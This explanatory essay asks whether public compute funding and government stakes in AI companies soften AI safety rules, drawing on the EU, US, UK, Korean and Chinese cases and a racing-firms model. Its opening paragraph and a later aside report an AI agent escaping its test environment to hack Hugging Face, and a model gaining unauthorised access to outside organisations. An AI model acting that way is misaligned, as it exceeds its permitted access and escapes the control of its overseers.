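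The Commission had strong reason to act. In the summer an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On October 9 the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers about models that had escaped human control.

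Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. That exemption was in the original law, so the gigafactories did not cause it.

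A government gives up almost nothing by demanding documents, so these steps are weak evidence that it would enforce the rules when doing so harmed its own interests. Stronger evidence would be something like ordering the withdrawal of a model that thousands of European businesses use every day. The Commission also prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that companies will decide from the first months of enforcement whether to take the rules seriously.

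### One office on both sides

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) tasks the AI Office with investigating breaches of the AI Act and supporting "the accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. These two roles make it a multiple-purpose regulator in Carrigan's sense. Its operating costs come from the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme, which exists to spread digital technology.

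The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists separate units within the office for safety, regulation and innovation policy. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that more than 40 of the office's 140-plus staff worked in the safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. However, Virkkunen speaks for both promotion and regulation. She has called the gigafactories' computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe" and has announced the first enforcement of the rules. The US Atomic Energy Commission's regulators were in a similar position after 1961, because the same commissioners oversaw both promotion and regulation.

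Carrigan found the most harm where an agency had to help and restrain the same people. For now, the AI Office mostly helps European companies and restrains American ones, so the conflict between the two roles may be mild. Mistral is the most likely exception, because it makes general-purpose models, runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres and asked for the delay. If Mistral wins gigafactory money, a researcher could compare how the office responds to similar breaches by Mistral and OpenAI.

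The gigafactories could also weaken the rules because most of their chips will come from American companies. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm after the EU-US trade deal. President Trump has attacked the EU's technology rules, and a government that needs American chips for a €30 billion project has more to lose in a dispute over those rules. Nobody has shown that this affected the AI Act, and the new enforcement powers began on time.

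### Washington loosened first and paid later

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked a 2023 order by President Biden that had required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Most of his administration's support for AI came later. In July 2025 Congress let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they buy it, and Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres, open federal land to them and consider loans, grants and tax incentives.

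This order replaced one that Biden had signed a week before leaving office. Biden had also offered federal land for data centres, but asked developers who built there to help the government evaluate the security risks of the models they trained. Both presidents wanted to promote data centres, so that goal can't explain why only Biden attached a safety condition.

The US AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 within the Commerce Department, tested models under voluntary agreements with companies and could not stop a release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the promotional task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It kept testing models, and that September it reported serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because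 DeepSeek is a foreign competitor, this criticism did not conflict with the government's promotion of American technology.

Trump's public comments on AI risk changed in autumn 2026. On September 14 he called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). The change in tone imposed no requirements on companies. Federal support for data centres did not shrink in those two months, so it cannot explain the change.

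### The fight over state laws

With no federal law on frontier AI, some states passed their own. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December.

California and New York also pay for compute, or plan to. California's law set up a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, although the state had not yet committed the money to build it. New York has paid for much of Empire AI, a computing centre that universities in the state share. California has a far larger stake in the industry through income tax, since its budget relies heavily on what wealthy residents earn from technology shares. The state still passed its law, but this stake may have softened it, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that AI companies strongly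 opposed.

Republicans in Congress tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband grants.

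The grants are conditional support, like the farm payments described earlier, except that these states risk losing them for keeping a rule rather than breaking one. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a state that needs the broadband money might weaken its AI law, or never pass one, even without a court ruling against such laws.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The American government also buys AI, and in 2026 its defence department tried to remove safety limits that one supplier, Anthropic, had set for itself. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

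In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. The same day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained limits similar to those Anthropic wanted.

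Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

Pentagon officials said they did not plan to do either of the things Anthropic feared, that the law already limited surveillance, and that an elected government should decide how its forces use a lawful tool. They argued that if a supplier could add its own conditions, commanders might lose access to a system in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do.

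The dispute was over a company's own limits rather than a public safety rule, but where there are few binding rules, safety depends heavily on such limits. The threat did not change Anthropic's position, perhaps because the contract was worth only a small part of its sales. A company that relied mainly on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain is the best place to look for a link between funding and rules, because its government changed course on both within a year. Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In August it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the previous Conservative government had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

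In January 2025 British Prime Minister Keir Starmer adopted a plan to increase public compute twentyfold by 2030, and that June the government revived the Edinburgh supercomputer. It set up a Sovereign AI fund of up to £500 million, which can buy stakes in British AI companies and give them time on public machines. Ministers had meant to publish an AI bill around the end of 2024 but delayed it, and by June 2025 they were planning a broader bill for a later session of Parliament. The bill still had no date in December 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, December 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

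The British government promised AI safety rules while it was cutting compute funding, and postponed them once it was paying for more. This is consistent with funding weakening the will to regulate, but other changes in the same months could also explain the delay. Trump returned to office and opposed AI regulation, and British ministers wanted a trade deal with the United States. The economy was weak, and the government had made growth its priority, which would lead it both to fund compute and to avoid new rules. Artists and publishers were also fighting a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work, and ministers did not want that fight to stop a safety bill from passing.

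The department that pays for compute also runs the AI Security Institute, one of the strongest government teams that test frontier models. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. On the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services, so the department was seeking business from a company whose models its institute tests. The institute kept its money and staff and continued to publish unflattering results about companies' safeguards. It can do little else, because companies cooperate with it voluntarily and the bill that was supposed to make their promises legally binding has not become law.

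### South Korea's combined law

South Korea promotes and restricts AI in the same law, the AI Framework Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. The act directs the government to support research, data centres and small AI companies. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content, to take extra care with AI in areas such as health and lending, and to manage the risks of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers nearly all of the act.

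The ministry also has a direct interest in particular models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and SK Telecom, to compete to build a national AI model with public chips and data, and it drops weaker teams as the contest goes on. Two months later the government agreed to buy about 50,000 NVIDIA chips. If a winning model grows large enough for the safety duty to apply, the ministry will have to regulate a model it selected and paid for.

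Fines under the Korean law are at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. According to Korean officials, no model met all the criteria for the safety duty when the law took effect. A company would barely notice such a fine, so the law depends on firms wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry, which also supplies chips. That could work, since losing the chips would hurt a firm far more than the fine, but the law does not make the chips conditional on compliance.

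Still, South Korea funds AI compute heavily and passed a binding law, though nobody was forcing it to. Combining industry funding and safeguards in one statute may even have helped it pass, since legislators who wanted either one could vote for the same bill.

### China's softened draft

China regulated AI early. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their models, and many must pass a security assessment first. The state also set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for chips in 2024 and one of 60 billion yuan for AI companies in 2025. Some cities give start-ups vouchers for computing time, and some provinces reduce the electricity bills of data centres that use Chinese chips.

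The drafting of the 2023 measures is the clearest sign of promotion affecting a rule. In April the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft that made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. By July the regulator had co-authors, including the planning commission and the industry ministry, which promote the technology. The final version required companies only to take effective measures to improve their data, and it exempted research and any service not offered to the public. Chinese companies and academics had also objected to the draft, and probably no model could have met its requirements.

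China later tightened some of its rules. It has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. One article of its revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state both to build computing infrastructure and to strengthen supervision of AI safety. But the government left a general AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan after listing it for two years. Most of the binding rules concern what models may say, which the Communist Party cares about whether or not it funds the models. China has relied mainly on guidelines and company promises to address the risk that a very capable model escapes control or helps to build a weapon.

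### Did the money loosen the rules?

The order of events mostly does not fit the explanation that governments were protecting their investments. Trump revoked the reporting rule before his administration had much money in AI. The European Commission proposed its delay eight months before it opened the gigafactory tender, and it still has no contract. But politicians can want a project to succeed long before they pay for it, so the policy behind the spending could still have influenced these decisions. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, first promised €20 billion for gigafactories in February 2025, nine months before the proposed delay.

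The Commission began enforcing the duties of model makers on time, but delayed the high-risk duties, which fall mainly on companies that use AI in recruitment, lending or products. Gigafactory customers will train and run AI models, so a Commission that wanted to protect its investment would have started by easing the duties of model makers. This is evidence that compute funding did not cause the delay. It fits a simpler explanation, that many European companies face the high-risk duties and very few make frontier models.

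Rivalry between countries probably explains more of the leniency than the funding does, because it can lead governments to both fund compute and relax rules, even if neither affects the other. Virkkunen justified the gigafactories by the need to keep up, and Trump gives competition with China as a reason for the data centres and for opposing strict rules. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Within a month the EU had announced its gigafactory money and the Commission had decided to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

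Public funding for compute and setbacks for AI safety rules are not always linked. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it the following year after companies and the governor complained, although the state had no large public compute programme. Canada promised C$2 billion for compute in 2024, and its AI bill died the next January only because the prime minister suspended Parliament for unrelated reasons. New York and South Korea funded compute and also passed new AI rules.

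These cases are too few and too different to settle whether funding compute weakens safety rules, and there is no proper control group. Nearly every government able to write its own AI law also funds compute, and the few that do not tend to have small AI industries and little reason to regulate frontier models. The evidence shows at most that funding does not reliably lead to weaker rules, and that Britain's postponed bill is the case most consistent with a link between the two.

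There is better evidence that governments have deliberately used money against safety limits. In the Pentagon dispute and the threat to broadband grants, officials named the limit they wanted removed and the penalty for keeping it, so their motive doesn't have to be inferred from the timing. Hegseth and Trump were using government spending to get what they wanted, unlike the minister who leaves a defective plant open for fear of losing a loan.

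## Would public compute or government shares in AI companies weaken AI safety rules?

Public money could make AI less safe in two ways. Officials might stop enforcing rules that threaten the government's investment, as some did in older industries. The money might also make companies less careful, even if enforcement stayed the same. Economists have modelled this second effect for compute.

### A race between companies that buy compute

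Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe firms racing to build a powerful AI system. Each firm buys compute at a price r. It spends an amount x on making its system perform better and an amount y on making it safe. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B x^β

s = A y^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how well the firm turns compute into safety and performance, and α and β measure how quickly each grows as the firm spends more. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as the system becomes more capable. Capability doesn't affect safety if θ is 0, while doubling performance halves s if θ is 1.

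The number s is the odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance. Multiplying all the firms' chances together gives σ, the chance that nobody causes one. A firm's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of the total performance of all the firms. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every firm d. Each firm therefore expects to gain

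σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

Racing firms neglect safety because a firm that spends more on performance takes some of the expected prize from its rivals but shares the extra danger with them.

Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the spending at which no firm could do better by changing its own plans. When the firms are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. (The paper's introduction words this condition the other way round, but its equations support this version.) Combining the first two equations shows where the threshold comes from:

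s = (A ÷ B^θ) × y^α ÷ x^(θβ)

Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ), so s falls when θ is above α/β. The firm could offset the drop by moving compute from performance to safety, but competition discourages this.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and two firms each have 9-to-1 odds of avoiding disaster. The chance that both avoid it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Compute then becomes cheaper, and each firm doubles both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, each firm's odds fall to about 7.6 to 1, and the chance that both avoid disaster falls to 78 percent. If θ is 0.5, each firm's odds rise to about 10.7 to 1, and the chance rises to 84 percent.

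Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite one experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew larger, which is weak evidence that θ is low. But those models only answered questions, so the result may not apply to more capable systems such as the AI agent that escaped from its test environment in 2026.

### Giving the subsidy to one company

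The results differ if a government makes compute cheap for only one firm. A small discount can make a disaster more likely, for the same reason as before. A very large discount makes the chance of avoiding disaster approach 100 percent, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured firm can use its cheap compute for safety.

This depends on two assumptions. First, a disaster must hurt the firms (d > 0), because otherwise a firm with no hope of the prize has no reason to be careful. Second, the prize must stay the same size however good the winning system is. If a better system earned more money, the favoured firm would have a reason to keep pushing for performance after its rivals gave up.

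Jensen and colleagues also considered which of two unequal firms a government should help with a moderate discount. If safety gets much harder as capability grows, helping the stronger firm is safer than helping the weaker one, because it reduces the pressure on the leader. At high values of θ, helping neither is safest. This suggests a risk in the policies of the European Union and South Korea, which both fund compute to help their own companies catch up with American ones. The risk is probably small for now, because the American leaders have little reason to rush in response to rivals that far behind.

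Subsidising the more cautious firm can go wrong too. Suppose one firm thinks a disaster would be very costly and its rival does not. The subsidy may lead the rival to cut corners to keep up, which can outweigh the cautious firm's extra spending on safety. Jensen and colleagues found that the subsidy reliably helps only if the firms differ instead in how hard they think safety is, the rival greatly underestimates the difficulty, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

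These results were checked at many sets of values but not proved. They also come from a model in which firms choose only once, cannot enter or leave the race, and know everything about each other.

For a government that regulates AI, the model's most important omission is a regulator. The only government in the model sets compute prices, cares solely about safety and has no rules to enforce, so the model can't show whether a subsidy makes officials lenient. It does show that leniency would matter most when θ is high, because a government that makes compute cheaper then needs credible rules more than it did before. In the example, a rule requiring odds of at least 9 would prevent the fall to 7.6, provided firms expected the government to enforce it.

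### From Intel to OpenAI

Shares would give a government a more direct interest in AI companies than cheap compute does. The main debate about government shares has been in the United States, where the Trump administration had already bought shares in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel. The money came from grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip making, and from related funds. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

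By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, though other chip companies had gained too. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, counted 30 announced federal stakes worth $26.7 billion. The Intel stake shows that a government can acquire shares quickly and profit from them. But it is a poor test of how government shares affect safety regulation, because no federal agency decides whether Intel's chips are too dangerous for Americans to buy.

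OpenAI CEO Sam Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that AI companies could give the government shares, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. In June 2026 Trump said he was discussing a way to make the American public "a partner with the companies". On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, which would be worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same share into a fund that would pay the public.

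The offer came days after the government delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win favour.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more than 5 percent. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the Senate on June 18, would require AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue to give the government a 50 percent stake. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones for the government, which would halve existing owners' stakes. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and put representatives on each company's board.

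Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced a deal by then, though their talks may have continued. Axios called the talks very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

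### Would shares make regulators softer?

In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that lower the value of a company the government partly owns. According to Quartz, Senator Elizabeth Warren has a similar worry and adds that the government would have a strong reason to rescue the companies if they failed.

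The federal government already has a stake in profitable AI companies, because it taxes their profits at 21 percent. If it also owned 5 percent of a company, it would have a claim on 5 percent of the remaining profits, for a total of about 25 percent:

0.21 + 0.05 × 0.79 ≈ 0.25

With half the shares, the government's total interest in the company's profits would be about 60 percent. By this measure, OpenAI's offer would add little to the government's interest, while the Sanders bill would nearly triple it. The same calculation weakens the case for a popular alternative, taxing the companies more instead of owning them, because a government that taxes an industry heavily can depend on it just as much. Japan, for example, earns far more from taxing tobacco than from its shares in Japan Tobacco.

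An important difference between shares and taxes is that everyone can see a share's price. If a safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a 5 percent government stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. Once the company's shares trade publicly, reporters could publish that loss the same day, but nobody would publish the future tax revenue the government had lost.

The loss would be even more visible if the government sent people cheques. Sanders estimates in his press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the fund could pay each American more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5 percent of its value. A safety rule that lowered the whole industry's value by 10 percent would then cost each person about $100 a year. The owners of American tobacco quotas opposed smoking controls for much the same reason, and Sanders's fund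 would give nearly every voter a similar financial interest.

Alaska's Permanent Fund, which Altman uses as a model, avoids much of this problem. Alaska puts part of its oil royalties into the fund, which invests in companies and property around the world. A rule that reduced oil drilling would shrink future payments into the fund but barely affect the investments that pay for this year's cheques. An AI fund could protect itself in the same way by gradually selling its shares and buying other assets. Sanders's fund would lose its votes if it did this, so the government would have to choose between controlling AI companies and escaping the conflict of interest.

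The Sanders bill would also leave its fund short of cash. The fund would owe the public about $350 billion a year at Sanders's valuation, but the bill bars any payment that would require selling shares, and the leading AI labs pay no dividends. The commission would be under pressure to sell shares anyway or to push the companies for profits.

Some people think public ownership might make agencies stricter. Universal Asset Owners' *When the state joins the cap table* suggests that it could lead people to expect more accountability. Evidence from other industries is mixed. American regulators fined publicly owned polluters less often than private ones, but Japan's nuclear regulator was strict with state-controlled TEPCO.

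### Owning one company or all of them

A government that owned shares in OpenAI alone would have a reason to favour it over its competitors. Suppose a safety delay cost OpenAI $85 billion in value and its customers moved to rivals, whose combined value rose by $60 billion. A government with 5 percent of OpenAI would lose about $4.3 billion. If it owned 5 percent of every lab, it would lose only about $1.3 billion, so officials would find it easier to hold back one dangerous model. The American government's position with COVID-19 vaccines was similar to owning shares in every lab, because it had bought vaccines from several companies.

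Owning part of every lab doesn't help with a rule that slows down the whole industry, because no rival would gain. But the model of the race provides an argument on the other side. If one owner held all the firms, it would not care which of them won. Adding up the payoffs of n firms gives

σ − (1 − σ)nd − r × (all the compute they buy)

The firms' chances of winning drop out of the common owner's payoff because they always add up to 1. Spending on performance therefore adds cost and danger without benefiting the owner, who would want every firm to slow down. The American Action Forum objects to common ownership for nearly the same reason. It expects government directors throughout the industry to weaken competition and slow innovation. Whether the slowdown is a benefit depends on how dangerous the race is.

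This argument again rests on the assumption that a better system isn't worth more money, which is clearly wrong for products such as Claude and ChatGPT. An American fund also would not own Chinese labs, so part of the race would continue. The Sanders bill would also forbid the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, which seems to rule out a joint slowdown.

### Would voting shares give control over safety?

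Sanders argues that voting shares would give the public "the ability to slow it down". The bill would require the fund's directors to advance public safety, along with goals such as workers' welfare and financial solvency, even when doing so hurt the company's finances, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Ordinary directors can't put public safety so far ahead of profit, so the shares would give the government a power that its 9.9 percent stake in Intel does not.

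But with exactly half of the votes, the commission could only block decisions. It could refuse to approve a merger or a new chief executive, but it could not make a company hire more safety researchers unless some other directors agreed. Managers also usually decide whether to release a model, and the board may never vote on it. To control releases, the commission's directors would first have to persuade the board to require board approval for each one.

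The bill has several protections against capture. Commissioners could not own AI shares, have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving. At most four could belong to the same party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The nuclear commissioner Christopher Hanson had the same protection when Trump dismissed him in 2025.

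A president who controlled the commission could also use the votes to weaken safety. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands because the government had no say in its decisions. Huddleston and DeHaven ask how that dispute would have gone if the government had been both a customer and a large shareholder. With half the board, the government could have blocked Anthropic's decision to sue. This use of the votes seems a more serious risk than leniency, because officials have already tried to remove a company's safety limits without owning any shares.

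Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders go further than the bill in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), proposing to turn both companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them. They argue that without investors to please, the laboratories could cooperate and train fewer models. That might slow the AI race. But the US Atomic Energy Commission owned its laboratories, and its reactor division still made safety researchers cut unwelcome findings from their reports. Public AI laboratories would need an outside regulator as much as private ones do.

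### Do taxpayers deserve a return?

Defenders of federal stakes say taxpayers should get something back when the government supports a company. This argument is good for the Intel deal, which turned grants into shares, but weaker for OpenAI, which has raised most of its money privately. Sanders argues instead that AI companies built their products from humanity's books, art and conversations without paying for them. Huddleston and DeHaven reply that taking half of a company's stock without compensation would probably violate the Constitution.

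None of these arguments requires the government to hold voting shares for long. A government could collect the money through taxes or sell its shares soon after receiving them. Both options would leave it with some interest in the industry's growth without giving politicians a vote on what the companies build.

### Does AI differ from banks and carmakers?

*The Shareholder's Brake*, from the investor newsletter Scenarica, argues that earlier government stakes caused little trouble because a regulator and a shareholder both want a bank to be solvent and a carmaker to be profitable. It argues that AI is different because a safety regulator may have to stop the growth that gives the shares their value.

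Regulators sometimes impose costly measures on companies. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its management, and kept the limit for seven years. Car safety regulators order expensive recalls. From 2009 to 2013 the US Treasury owned much of General Motors, some of whose cars had a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. The regulator considered investigating in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. GM recalled the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, and a compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths. The case shows that a safety regulator and a shareholder can want different things from a carmaker, but not that ownership made the regulator lenient, since it had made the same mistake before the government owned any shares.

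Tobacco is an even clearer counterexample to the claim that AI is the first industry in which safety and growth conflict, because effective regulation means selling fewer cigarettes.

The second half of the argument is stronger. Investors value AI labs mainly for their expected future earnings, so a limit on capability would reduce a lab's value by a larger percentage than closing one reactor would reduce a large power company's. A government that wanted to limit the most capable models might also have to restrain every lab at once. The closest precedent is climate policy, which may require shutting down a whole industry rather than a single plant. If the government stopped AI companies from growing, their investors might expect compensation, as investors in German coal plants did, especially if the government owned some of the shares.

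### Conditions on compute and grants

A government could offer AI companies compute on condition that they follow safety rules, instead of owning the companies. Jensen and colleagues suggest research on contracts in which a company commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute. But a company can use the same chips for safety or performance. If a government gave it compute for safety research only, the company could move its own chips from safety to performance and end up no safer.

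The more a firm needs government support, the more the conditions attached to it can change the firm's behaviour. Suppose following a condition would delay a lab's next model and cost it $5 billion, and officials would catch a breach and withdraw the support half the time. The lab would comply only if the support were worth more than $10 billion to it. The EU's offer for all seven gigafactories combined is only a little more than that, and the Pentagon contract that Anthropic gave up was worth far less.

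Conditions should therefore work best on universities, start-ups and companies that rely on public chips, such as the teams building South Korea's national model. They will do little to restrain OpenAI or Anthropic while private investors keep funding them, but this could change quickly. The hosts of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast disagreed about OpenAI's finances. One stressed its easy access to money, and the other stressed its losses. If private funding ran out, a government could demand far more in return for a rescue, but it would also have a larger stake in the company afterwards.

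Governments have more power over things that private money can't buy, such as permission to release a model, sell it in Europe or connect a data centre to the grid, so access is a better bargaining tool than cash. Washington delayed GPT-5.6 without owning any of OpenAI. But officials can also use access to demand weaker safety limits, as the dispute with Anthropic showed.

One advantage of public data centres over grants is that the operator can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it can tell when someone is training a very large model. In Europe, however, a condition in the governments' purchase contracts would bind only the companies that build the centres, so governments would have to write separate conditions for the AI developers who use the public share. As with farm payments, a modest penalty, such as cutting a developer's computing time by 5 percent for each breach,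 would probably be the most credible.

### Which older cases carry over

The older industries resemble AI in different ways.

| Case | The state's stake | Rivalry between states | Military use | How visible the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors, 1950s–1970s | Prestige and research money | Strong | Yes | Low until an accident |
| Offshore oil | Billions a year in income | Weak | Little | Low until a blowout |
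| Tobacco | Large taxes, sometimes ownership | Weak | None | High, in health statistics |
| Medicines | Grants and purchases | Some, over vaccines | Little | Mixed |
| Boeing | Exports, jobs and defence supplies | Some, with Europe | Yes | High after a crash |
| Frontier AI | Small so far, very large under the Sanders bill | Strong | Yes | High for everyday harms, low for catastrophes |

The Atomic Energy Commission is the closest historical parallel. American officials were in a hurry then because they were competing with the Soviet Union, as they are now because they are competing with China. But the commission employed or paid nearly all the experts on reactors, while AI companies employ most of the experts on frontier models. In that respect, AI regulators are more like the Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing check much of its own aircraft.

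The reassuring results from tobacco are the least applicable to AI. Governments can count smokers, but nobody can count near misses with a dangerous AI model unless companies report them. AI also raises the fear that a rival state will gain a military advantage, which tobacco did not. Officials' preference for rules that cost the treasury little does apply to AI, so governments may be willing to require labels and safety reports but far less willing to limit how capable a model can be.

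The comparison with medicines works well for AI products that people choose for themselves. A hospital buying a diagnostic system would value a strict regulator's approval, so the system's makers might want a strict regulator too. This incentive gives no reason to expect strict rules for models that could help someone build a weapon, because the victims would not be the customers.

The lesson from offshore oil that transfers most easily to AI is the difficulty of staffing a regulator. The Minerals Management Service could not match oil company salaries, and AI companies pay far more than oil companies. Foreign regulators may help less than they did with the 737 MAX, because the European AI Office could keep a model out of Europe, but that would not stop its developer from training a more dangerous one at home.

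### Predictions that researchers could check

Several of these claims will become testable if governments go ahead with their plans.

- If shares make regulators lenient, and the United States buys into OpenAI alone, its models should get through government review faster than equally capable models from Anthropic or Google. If the government owns the same share of every lab, this gap should not appear, but rules for the whole industry should weaken.
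- The Intel stake can already provide a test. The Commerce Department holds the shares and also licenses exports of advanced chips to China. If the stake affects its decisions, it should have approved more of Intel's requests after August 2025, compared with those of other chip makers. The comparison won't be clean, because the administration has also sought a share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from some sales in China.
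- If investors expect leniency, the share price of a company that the government partly owns should fall less than its rivals' prices when officials announce a new safety rule. An expectation of compensation would have the same effect.
- If safety gets much harder as models improve, companies should spend a smaller share of their compute on safety, or have more serious incidents, after compute becomes cheaper. Researchers could compare developers who receive public computing time with similar developers who don't, but only if companies disclose how they divide their compute.
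- If conditions work only on companies that need the support, start-ups should accept safety conditions on public compute, while the richest labs negotiate exemptions or go elsewhere. Officials should also waive the conditions most often for the developers that their own government chose as national champions.
- If voting shares strengthen safety, a body like Sanders's commission should sometimes vote to delay a profitable product. The bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, so anyone could count how often this happened and whether it became rarer as the public's payments grew.
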